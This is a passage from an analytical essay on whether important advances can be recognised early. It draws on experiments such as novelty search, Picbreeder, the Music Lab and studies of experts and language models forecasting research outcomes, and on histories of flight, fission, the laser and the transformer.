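These results are weak evidence about funded research with a known aim, such as a vaccine against a particular disease. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, and a vaccine programme can test far fewer candidates. Straight-line distance is also a much cruder guide than most researchers use. Heading for the exit would have worked if the score had measured distance along the corridors. That requires a map of the maze, and theory and earlier failures often give researchers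 a partial equivalent. The program also detects the exit immediately and without extra work, whereas the importance claim concerns advances that people may reach without noticing. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better", and suggest using goals to refine whatever it finds.

### Picbreeder

Stanley's group also ran Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that calculated the brightness of every point from its position. A visitor chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the program bred the next set from those. Visitors could publish a picture at any point, and others could continue breeding from it. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures in seven years.

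In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) traced one of the site's best-known pictures, which resembles a skull, back through 74 generations to pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They say that users chose these earlier pictures for their own appeal and were not trying to make a skull. They also report from experience that trying to breed a butterfly or a flower is futile, while beginners with no plan often reach an attractive picture within 10 to 30 generations.

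Woolley and Stanley then used six pictures from the site as targets for an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm that had produced the pictures, but it favoured candidates that looked more like the target. It could reproduce the simpler pictures only with much larger networks than the originals, and it could not reproduce the complex ones.

The skull's family tree is good evidence that a stepping stone need not look like what it leads to, because the site recorded every step as it happened. It's weaker evidence that nobody could have spotted a promising ancestor. People looked up the skull's ancestors because the skull turned out well, and without a count of the crescents and dishes that led nowhere, we can't tell how often such pictures led to something good. Picbreeder's users also exercised judgement by keeping pictures with interesting features, such as symmetry, and those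 features often proved useful later.

The experiment with targets makes deliberate search look worse than it is. The search had to find one particular skull, which the original users never had to do, whereas a funder who wants a vaccine will accept any that works. The search also used an automatic measure of resemblance instead of a person's judgement, and that measure may account for some of the failures.

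### Early chance in the Music Lab

People may take up only one of several candidates, even when others are also good enough to build on. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied how this happens with songs, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, the Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Most of the participants were recruited through a site popular with teenagers.

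Some visitors chose songs without knowing what anyone else had downloaded, and their downloads measured each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of people. A song could therefore do well in one world and badly in another only through chance, which visitors amplified by following one another.

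Songs differed more in popularity when visitors could see the counts, and their success was harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five.

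Unlike songs, technologies have to pass practical tests. An aeroplane has to fly, for example, which limits how successful fashion can make a bad design. But early luck may matter more for technologies, because adopting a design can improve it, whereas downloading a song does not. Engineers who adopt a design find and fix its faults, and suppliers and training courses grow up around it. A design that got ahead by chance can therefore become the better one. The Music Lab did not test this, but it shows that a forecaster who judged every candidate's merits correctly could still be wrong about which one people would build on.

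### Experts' ratings before and after the work

Experiments on research ideas match the problem more closely than those on songs or mazes. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford first collected project ideas from human researchers and from an AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts who rated the ideas gave the AI's higher scores. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, 19 of them from humans and 24 from the AI.

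The researchers chose their topics, but Si's team assigned the ideas at random without saying where they came from. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for most papers. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the work, and the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores moved exactly in step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

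| Score | Source of idea | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Excitement | Human | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Excitement | AI | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | Human | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

The AI's ideas fell much further in the ratings than the human ones and ended up below them, although with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance. The correlations matter more for foresight, because they show that within each group, the ideas experts had preferred on paper turned out hardly any better than the rest.

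The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments were run, many had assumed that the method would succeed and scored the idea accordingly. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and depended entirely on the experiments. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or used too much computing power. Some of the AI's ideas had also impressed people by proposing large studies with native speakers or experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic checks to save money. When Si and colleagues excluded the six affected ideas, the scores of the AI's ideas still dropped significantly more.

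The correlation of 0.16 for the human ideas is based on only 19 projects, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Experts may have had moderate foresight that the study was too small to detect. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which pushes the correlation towards zero. And the ideas were similar, since they all proposed new ways of prompting a language model and had to fit into three months. Experts may be better at telling a very good idea from a hopeless one than at ranking ideas of similar quality.

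The excitement score comes closest to the importance claim, because the review form asked whether the work would change the field and be very influential. But the "after" score is still a forecast, because reviewers gave it after seeing only the projects' results. The study did not measure what other people later built on them.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Comparing two ideas should be easier than scoring a single idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that AI conference papers had tested against each other, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems.

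Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs from their own areas, with five experts on each pair. The majority was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin. Counting only the expert who did best on each topic raises this to 60 per cent, but nobody could have identified those experts beforehand. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, far less than a researcher would spend before committing a year to a project.

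Wen's team also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It got 64.4 per cent of the 45 pairs right (29 pairs), and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. To stop the model from remembering the answers, the team made sure that every pair in the larger set included at least one method published after the model's training data ended in June 2024, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. The test was still retrospective, but memory is unlikely to explain the result.

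Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which slightly understates the result. The models had to answer each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and got no credit if their answer changed. Independent random guesses would score only 25 per cent under this rule. Even so, what the model had learned from papers was of limited use until it was trained on thousands of past results.

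The team also tried 33 comparisons based on unpublished projects from Si's study. The trained system got 21 right, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Results depend heavily on the test, as a follow-up study shows. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public benchmark leaderboards and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on most of them. It scored 77.1 per cent on the rest, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. Both models had to judge each pair in both orders.

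Mule and colleagues trained and tested their model on ideas from the same years, so it could use what it had learned about later work to judge earlier work. The 77.1 per cent is therefore not really a forecasting score. They also tried 705 pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On these, the best version of their model scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0. Both are well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the small model had lost most of its advantage. On Wen's test set, the small model scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Wen's trained system.

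When Mule's team trained models to give reasons, the reasons were not always informative. One version came to give "more recent" as its reason for choosing an idea, even when the descriptions contained no dates. That version also did best on the newer pairs and on Wen's test set.

Even a perfect predictor of benchmark results would not show which idea matters most. A benchmark score measures closeness to a goal, as the straight-line distance did in the maze, and a method that loses to its rivals today can still be the one that later methods depend on. Using these predictions to choose which ideas to test would save money on ideas that don't work, but might also rule out ideas that are needed later.

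### Testing AI systems on the precursors of known successes

Two research projects in 2026 asked AI systems to look backwards from a success to the work that came before it. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 25 AI topics that had become well established by 2024, including large language models. For each topic, they searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for *precursor signals*, which are measurable signs that a line of work will become important, present before its importance is generally recognised. A candidate had to be rare at first, grow until 2023, and in 2024 reach at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Two researchers on the team checked the 125 candidates that passed and kept 66. One candidate the team traced was the retrieval-augmented language model, which looks up documents before it answers.

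The team gave seven AI systems the name of each topic and asked for at least ten early signals, using only evidence from before 2024. Three were large general models (GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-R1), two were smaller Qwen3 models that received 50 relevant papers, and two, Tongyi DeepResearch and DR-Tulu, ran their own searches. The team left out systems that scan the literature for growing topics, because those don't produce a list of precursors for a given topic.

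The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. If a topic has one validated signal and a system finds it among ten answers, precision is 10 per cent, recall is 100 per cent and F1 is 18 per cent.

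DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an F1 score of 10.1 per cent, and the others scored between 4.4 and 6.6 per cent. These scores are low partly because of how they were calculated. The team scored signals about problems and signals about methods separately, which made 30 lists, and more than half of the lists contained only one signal, so even a system that gave ten answers for each list and found every signal would average an F1 score of only about 33 per cent. Recall within the first ten answers is easier to interpret, and DeepSeek-R1 again did best, finding 18.5 per cent of the signals.

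The answer key was also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues took 100 answers that matched nothing in the key and had two people judge whether each was a plausible early signal. One accepted 57 and the other 49. But the judges already knew how AI had developed, and hindsight makes many things look plausible. The systems' typical mistake was to name a topic close to the right one but too broad or slightly different. That may not be precise enough for a funder choosing between neighbouring projects.

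The models may have scored higher because they already knew how the topics had developed. The training data of the large general models runs past 2023, and the team could only instruct them to ignore what they had learned about later events. For the other systems, the team blocked later papers from the search results, but this could not remove what a model had learned in training. The low scores are more striking if the models had this help, and also because the question named the successful topic, which a forecaster in 2019 would have had to guess.

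AI systems have done better when they could choose from a list. Jansen (2026), in *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, used a language model to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers and link each one to the earlier contributions it built on. Jansen made 2,000 problems from contributions published between 2021 and 2025. Each problem describes a new technology and lists 100 earlier contributions. Some are real prerequisites for the technology, and the rest are on similar subjects. The model has to rank the 100 by how likely each is to be a prerequisite.

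The score, mean average precision, is higher when a model ranks the real prerequisites earlier. For each problem, it takes the share of correct items in the ranking down to each real prerequisite and averages those shares. If a technology has two prerequisites and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all the problems. Random ordering scores 0.12. To check whether the models were relying on memory, Jansen compared each model's scores on technologies published before and after its training data ended.

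| Model | Training data end | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | December 2023 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 nano | May 2024 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | June 2025 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
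| GPT-5.4 mini | August 2025 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

All eleven models did slightly better on the older technologies, by 0.02 to 0.06. Jansen suggests that the models may have read some of the relevant papers in training. The newer problems may also be harder. Memory cannot account for most of the best scores, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.48 on technologies published after its training data ended. GPT-4o mini was barely better than chance, and the progress from there took about two years, so the figures will probably soon be out of date.

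The task is still some way from forecasting. In MacIntyre's story, the person who describes the wheel has already invented it, and Jansen's problems give the model a description of the later advance. The model only has to work out what that advance depends on, as a wheel depends on an axle. A forecaster has the 100 earlier contributions but no description of what will come of them, and has to reason the other way, from existing work to what it will make possible.

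## Case histories: flight, fission, the laser and the transformer

The ideas in these experiments were small, and researchers could test each in weeks or months. For inventions that changed an industry or a war, the evidence has to come from history. Powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction, the laser and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) are all well documented. For each, we can date the idea, the first working demonstration, when some insiders saw its importance, and when people in general did.

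### Flight

In May 1900 Wilbur Wright began his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute by saying he had long been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). He was less hopeful in 1901, when he told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years, as he recalled in a 1908 speech in Paris (reprinted in *Great Aviation Quotes*). The brothers' glider that year had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. They built a wind tunnel, measured model wings themselves, and flew within two years. Wilbur had kept working on the right problem despite being badly wrong about how long it would take to solve.

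The longest of the Wright brothers' four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes around a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, beside a road and a tram line. Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, describes how little notice anyone took. The brothers invited the local newspapers to their first trial at the pasture in 1904. About a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired, and after a second bad day none of them returned. A Dayton editor who often rode the tram with Orville once asked whether they had really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and the editor concluded it couldn't be news.

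The War Department also showed little interest. In October 1905 it told the Wrights that it would consider only devices already "brought to the stage of practical operation". It later wrote that it would take no further action until a machine had been shown to fly horizontally and carry an operator, although the Wrights' machine had been doing both for nearly two years.

Fred Kelly attributes much of the disbelief to eminent scientists, such as the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against flying machines in print two months before Kitty Hawk. Many people also confused aeroplanes with airships. Alberto Santos-Dumont had already circled the Eiffel Tower in an airship, so circling a pasture sounded like a lesser feat. Kelly rejects the story that the Wrights were secretive, and his evidence for 1904 and 1905 is good. But the brothers then stopped flying until 1908, as American Heritage's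 *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* notes, so doubters had no flights to watch in those years.

A few people believed the Wrights early. Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, watched them fly their first full circle in September 1904 and wrote about them in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. In December 1905 a member of the French Aero Club cabled relatives in Ohio and asked them to investigate. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, went to Dayton and questioned the neighbours, including a farmer who had seen the machine circle the field repeatedly. Weaver left convinced, but most of the club refused to believe his report. *Scientific American* accepted the brothers' claims in May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and public flights in France and Virginia that summer and autumn convinced almost everyone else.

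Most of the doubters did not believe that the aeroplane existed, although this history is often told as a failure to see the importance of an invention. But Fred Kelly gives two examples of people who accepted the flights and undervalued them. Alexander Graham Bell feared in 1907 that a speed of 34 miles an hour would make aeroplanes too dangerous to be practical. Orville thought that he and Wilbur might have sold the world rights for $10,000 just after Kitty Hawk.

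### Fission

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", as Priceonomics quotes him. Physicists at the time could split nuclei only by firing particles at them, which used far more energy than it released.

That month Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a way around this while crossing a London street. His idea, as summarised in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, was that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If each released neutron is absorbed in turn, one neutron becomes 2ⁿ after n steps, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ after 81 steps, which is roughly the number of atoms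 in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard knew what kind of reaction would release nuclear energy on a large scale, and that it could make a bomb. He did not know whether any element would undergo it. He suspected beryllium, partly because of inaccurate measurements. According to a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, beryllium's last neutron is so loosely bound that Szilard thought it took no energy to remove. The worked examples in his June 1934 patent application pass neutrons between carbon and beryllium, and depend on a heavier kind of neutron that nobody had observed. An earlier draft mentioned uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but he cut the passage.

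The Nuclear Weapon Archive calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. This is too generous, since he had no fuel, and the Nuclear Museum, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, notes that parts of his patent were wrong. The British War Office turned the patent down in October 1935, and an official reading it then had fair grounds to reject it.

According to the historian Weart, Szilard was the only person who concentrated on the problem throughout the five years before 1939. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing indium, his last hope, and finding that neutrons did not split it. He gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, asking to withdraw it. The next day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted their evidence that neutrons split uranium.

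When news of fission reached Szilard in January 1939, he saw at once that the fragments ought to give off spare neutrons. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris independently had the same idea and also detected the neutrons that spring. Several physicists thus saw what fission might lead to within weeks of learning about it.

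Fermi's part in this has become a standard example of experts failing to foresee an advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used it in 2017 to argue that human-level AI will arrive without clear warning. In his version, Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built a reactor that did.

The 10 per cent figure comes from Szilard's reminiscences, which give a different impression. Early in 1939 Szilard sent word to Fermi, through their colleague Isidor Rabi, that chain reactions should be kept secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means they might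 die of it.

Fermi therefore thought a chain reaction unlikely but possible. He gave the estimate within weeks of hearing about fission, before anyone at Columbia had looked for the neutrons. He had already raised the possibility at a meeting in Washington. By the summer he and Szilard had measured more neutrons coming out of uranium than going in, and for a time they believed that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* also reports a colleague's memory that Fermi looked out over Manhattan that winter, cupped his hands, and said that a little bomb of that size would make it all disappear. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi said nuclear power was 50 years off, but admits to having lost the citation.

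A forecaster who gives an event a 10 per cent chance is not wrong merely because it happens. Szilard thought that he and Fermi really disagreed about caution. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility that the reaction would work, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions.

Much was still missing in 1939. The physicist George Placzek pointed out that water absorbed too many neutrons, and Szilard turned to graphite. The graphite had to be free of boron, another strong absorber, which required help from the suppliers. Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, but the project was kept secret from the public until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

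Szilard's foresight was conditional, which Popper's argument allows. He worked out what would follow if an element existed that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed. From what was known in 1933, he could not tell whether such an element existed. But because he had already worked out the consequences, he knew which experiment to run and whom to warn within days of hearing about fission.

### The laser

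A laser produces light whose waves are all in step, so the beam stays narrow and carries information well. It works by stimulated emission, in which light passing an excited atom makes the atom give off more light of the same kind. Einstein described this in 1916. In 1957 and 1958, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow worked out how to build a laser, and Theodore Maiman operated the first one in May 1960.

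The economist Nathan Rosenberg made the laser his leading example of an invention whose importance people overlooked. His *Uncertainty and Technological Change* quotes Townes's recollection that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the grounds that light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers later transformed the telephone network. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first to use lasers and glass fibres, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

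Rosenberg's explanation is that the value of invention A often depends on invention B, which may not exist yet. To see what a laser could do for telephones, the lawyers would have needed to know about optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was useless over long distances. A loss of L decibels leaves a fraction 10^(−L/10) of the light. Ordinary glass fibre then lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, which leaves 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the light after one kilometre, or effectively none. At 20 decibels per kilometre, a hundredth of the light remains after a kilometre, which is enough to detect and amplify.

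Missing complements account for other famous misjudgements. Thomas Watson of IBM saw almost no market for computers in the late 1940s, when a computer filled a room and depended on some 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been roughly right about that machine. Watson did not foresee the transistor's effect on computers. Electric power also needed complements, including electric motors and factories laid out to use them. About 40 years passed between the first commercial dynamos in the early 1880s and a measurable rise in factory productivity.

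Rosenberg gives further reasons why uses are hard to foresee. Inventors often set out to solve one narrow problem. British engineers, for example, built steam engines to pump water out of mines. People also tend to treat a new technology as a supplement to an old one, as when they expected railways to feed the canals. Finally, someone has to imagine a need for the technology. Guglielmo Marconi understood radio but thought of it as a way for ships to exchange private messages, while David Sarnoff, who later ran RCA, imagined music and news in every home.

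Sarnoff is hard to reconcile with the importance claim, and so is the rest of the laser's history. Despite the lawyers' initial refusal, Bell Labs applied for the patent in July 1958, under the title *Masers and Maser Communications System* (the laser was at first called an "optical maser"). Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had begun listing possible uses for the laser in his notebooks in 1957. In 1959, a year before the first laser was built, the Pentagon's research agency gave Gould's employer $999,000 to develop one, more than three times what the company had asked for.

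Even the missing complement could be described in advance. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that glass fibre would become practical for communications if its loss fell to 20 decibels per kilometre. The glass company Corning achieved this in 1970. Like Szilard, Kao and Hockham stated what the unknown invention had to do without knowing how to make it. Rosenberg's argument explains why such forecasts are hard to make and rarely come with reliable dates, but it does not show that they are impossible.

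Rosenberg also suggests defining a major innovation by its ability to induce further innovations and investment. This is sensible, but it means that an invention's importance partly consists of what others do later. An observer can therefore predict early on that an invention will be major, but cannot yet confirm it.

### The transformer

Before 2017 the best translation programs mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the recurrent network with a network in which every word draws directly on the others. For each word i, the network gives every word j a weight wᵢⱼ based on how relevant j seems, then computes the sum Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of numbers representing word j. In training it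 can do this for all the words at once, so chips that perform many calculations in parallel can train it much faster.

The transformer team's claims were modest compared with what followed. Their abstract reports a BLEU score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For English-to-French they scored 41.8 after training for three and a half days on eight processors, a small fraction of the usual computation. They also showed that the network could analyse grammar. In their conclusion they planned to try images, audio and video, but they did not predict a program that could hold a conversation or write software.

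Some of the transformer's inventors may have expected more. In a Financial Times feature reposted as *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, Noam Shazeer recalls hearing colleagues discuss the idea and joining them because it would make life "much, much better for all AI researchers". Ilya Sutskever, then at the AI company OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that the transformer's advantages had been clear to him the day after the paper appeared. Both men were speaking after the transformer had succeeded, so OpenAI's actions at the time are better evidence. In June 2018 it released GPT, a transformer that first learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then trained briefly on particular tasks. Google followed in October with BERT, another transformer that learned from large amounts of text before being adapted.

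This first stage, *pretraining*, was one of several additions that turned a translation program into today's language models. Another was scale, which grew from 117 million adjustable numbers in GPT to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. Engineers also had to reduce the memory that long texts require. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces the series of changes that did this, beginning in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make its models follow instructions. From 2024 several companies used it on a much larger scale to train models to reason through problems.

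The general public noticed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, had argued in 2020 that larger models would keep improving, and Patel's *Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory On $12K/year Salary* introduces him as one of the first to see this coming. Google, where the transformer began, was slower than OpenAI to turn it into a product. In Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), former employees said that ideas there needed approval from several layers of management, which can delay a company even when it has recognised an advance.

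#### How much of the progress came from the transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the transformer's contribution. They trained small LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of computing power and compared how well the models predicted text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

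The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error falls with compute C as aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer, with β larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain proportional to C^(1−α/β), which rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' growth figures imply that each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

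They extended these curves to the compute that leading models used in 2023 and estimated that training had become 3,360 times more efficient since the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of data for 3.7, and all the other changes in their estimate for about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and log 352 is 72 per cent of log 3,360.

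This suggests that people might miss a decisive advance because its full value may not show up in any experiment they are able to run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than its rivals in small tests and better in large ones. In the formula, this happens if b is larger than a, so that the two curves cross at some level of compute. A laboratory that tested only below the crossing would reject the better method, much as the goal-directed search in the maze discarded robots that set off in the right direction. The transformer did not have this problem, since it beat the LSTM in small tests too, but those tests could not directly show how large its lead would become.

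The 72 per cent figure is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

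Other researchers credit data more than network design. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that the main designs and training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while the data improved. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of yearly data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for better model designs. This result does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the 2019 starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of work on model design was to make huge amounts of compute usable, which their small experiments could not measure. They add that much of AI's progress over the previous two years came from reinforcement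 learning, which neither study covers.

It is therefore doubtful that any single advance was decisive here. The transformer has the best claim, because almost all later work used it and its advantage grew with scale. But most of that advantage appeared only once companies had bought enough processors, and pretraining had already worked with LSTMs. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a pretrained LSTM that beat the best existing systems at classifying texts. Credit for later results cannot be divided between the transformer and the other parts, just as the 40,000 conversations in the 1988 cable cannot be divided between the laser and the glass. A forecaster who picked the transformer in 2017 would have picked the right advance, but would still have needed to consider processors and pretraining to predict what would follow.

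### The four cases compared

The table gives the dates. Several are matters of judgement, particularly those for the idea, because most ideas have earlier versions.

| Case | Idea | First working demonstration | Recognition by some insiders | General recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 1799 (George Cayley's fixed-wing design); 1899 (the Wrights' method of control) | December 1903 | 1904–1906 | August–September 1908 |
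| Nuclear chain reaction | September 1933 | December 1942 | January–March 1939; Szilard from 1933 | August 1945 |
| Laser | 1916 (the physics); 1957–1958 (the design) | May 1960 | 1957–1959 | 1980s |
| Transformer | Early 2017 | June 2017 | 2017–2018 | November 2022 |

General recognition came after the first demonstration in all four cases, by a little under three years for the chain reaction, about five for flight and the transformer, and twenty or more for the laser. Insiders were much quicker: they saw the importance of the chain reaction and the laser before anyone had made either work, and OpenAI was building on the transformer within a year. These cases refute the importance claim if it means that *nobody* can recognise a decisive advance until others have built on it. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that few people recognise the advance early and those who do cannot say when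 the missing parts will become available.

The delays also had different causes. The Wrights' doubters could have settled the question with a day in Dayton, as Weaver did. The laser needed clearer glass, which more attention to the laser itself would not have produced. The transformer's lead over older designs became fully visible only in large and expensive training runs. Governments hid their work on the bomb from the public. The length of a delay is therefore weak evidence of anyone's foresight, or lack of it, unless we also know the cause.

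### The limits of famous cases

These inventions were selected because they succeeded. Rosenberg says he chose his examples to include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A collection of successes can show how many were recognised early, but not how often early enthusiasm was right, because that requires counting the failures people were also enthusiastic about.

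Such failures are easy to find. Between 1946 and 1961 the US government spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft, and none flew on nuclear power. Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues presented capsule networks, a new design for recognising images, at the same 2017 conference where Vaswani's team presented the transformer. Hinton was far more famous than any of the transformer's inventors, and the press took an interest, but few systems use capsules today. Someone who backed both designs in 2017 would now get credit for foreseeing the transformer's success, and hardly anyone would remember that they had also backed capsules.

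Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by asking students to read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He gave some students no information about the result and told others that one of the four had happened, naming different outcomes to different groups. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students told that the Gurkhas had won.

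In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they could not set that knowledge aside. They also judged facts that fitted the outcome they had been given to be more relevant. A modern reader of Szilard's patent can easily make the same mistake, noticing the neutrons and the chain reaction but passing over the beryllium.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about forecasting and AI, wrote in 2024 that he had failed to anticipate how much people would change their behaviour during the Covid pandemic without being ordered to, and how strongly the public would react to something like ChatGPT. Afterwards he felt he could have foreseen both with a little more effort, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight bias. He thinks the reaction to ChatGPT was very hard to foresee before GPT-2 appeared in 2019, but possible to foresee by the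 time of GPT-3 in 2020. He suggests checking a forecast for scenes that make no sense, such as full hospitals next to full restaurants. This check doesn't depend on hindsight, because it can be made before the outcome is known.

The four histories also depend partly on memory. Wilbur's 50 years, Fermi's 10 per cent, the Bell lawyers' refusal and Shazeer's enthusiasm all come from people recalling them later, when they knew how things had turned out. Other evidence dates from the time. The War Department's letters show that officials ignored a machine that already flew. Szilard's request to withdraw his patent shows that he gave up one day too early, and the title of the Bell Labs patent named the right use for a device that nobody had yet built.

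## How long recognition takes: citation, patent and tracing studies

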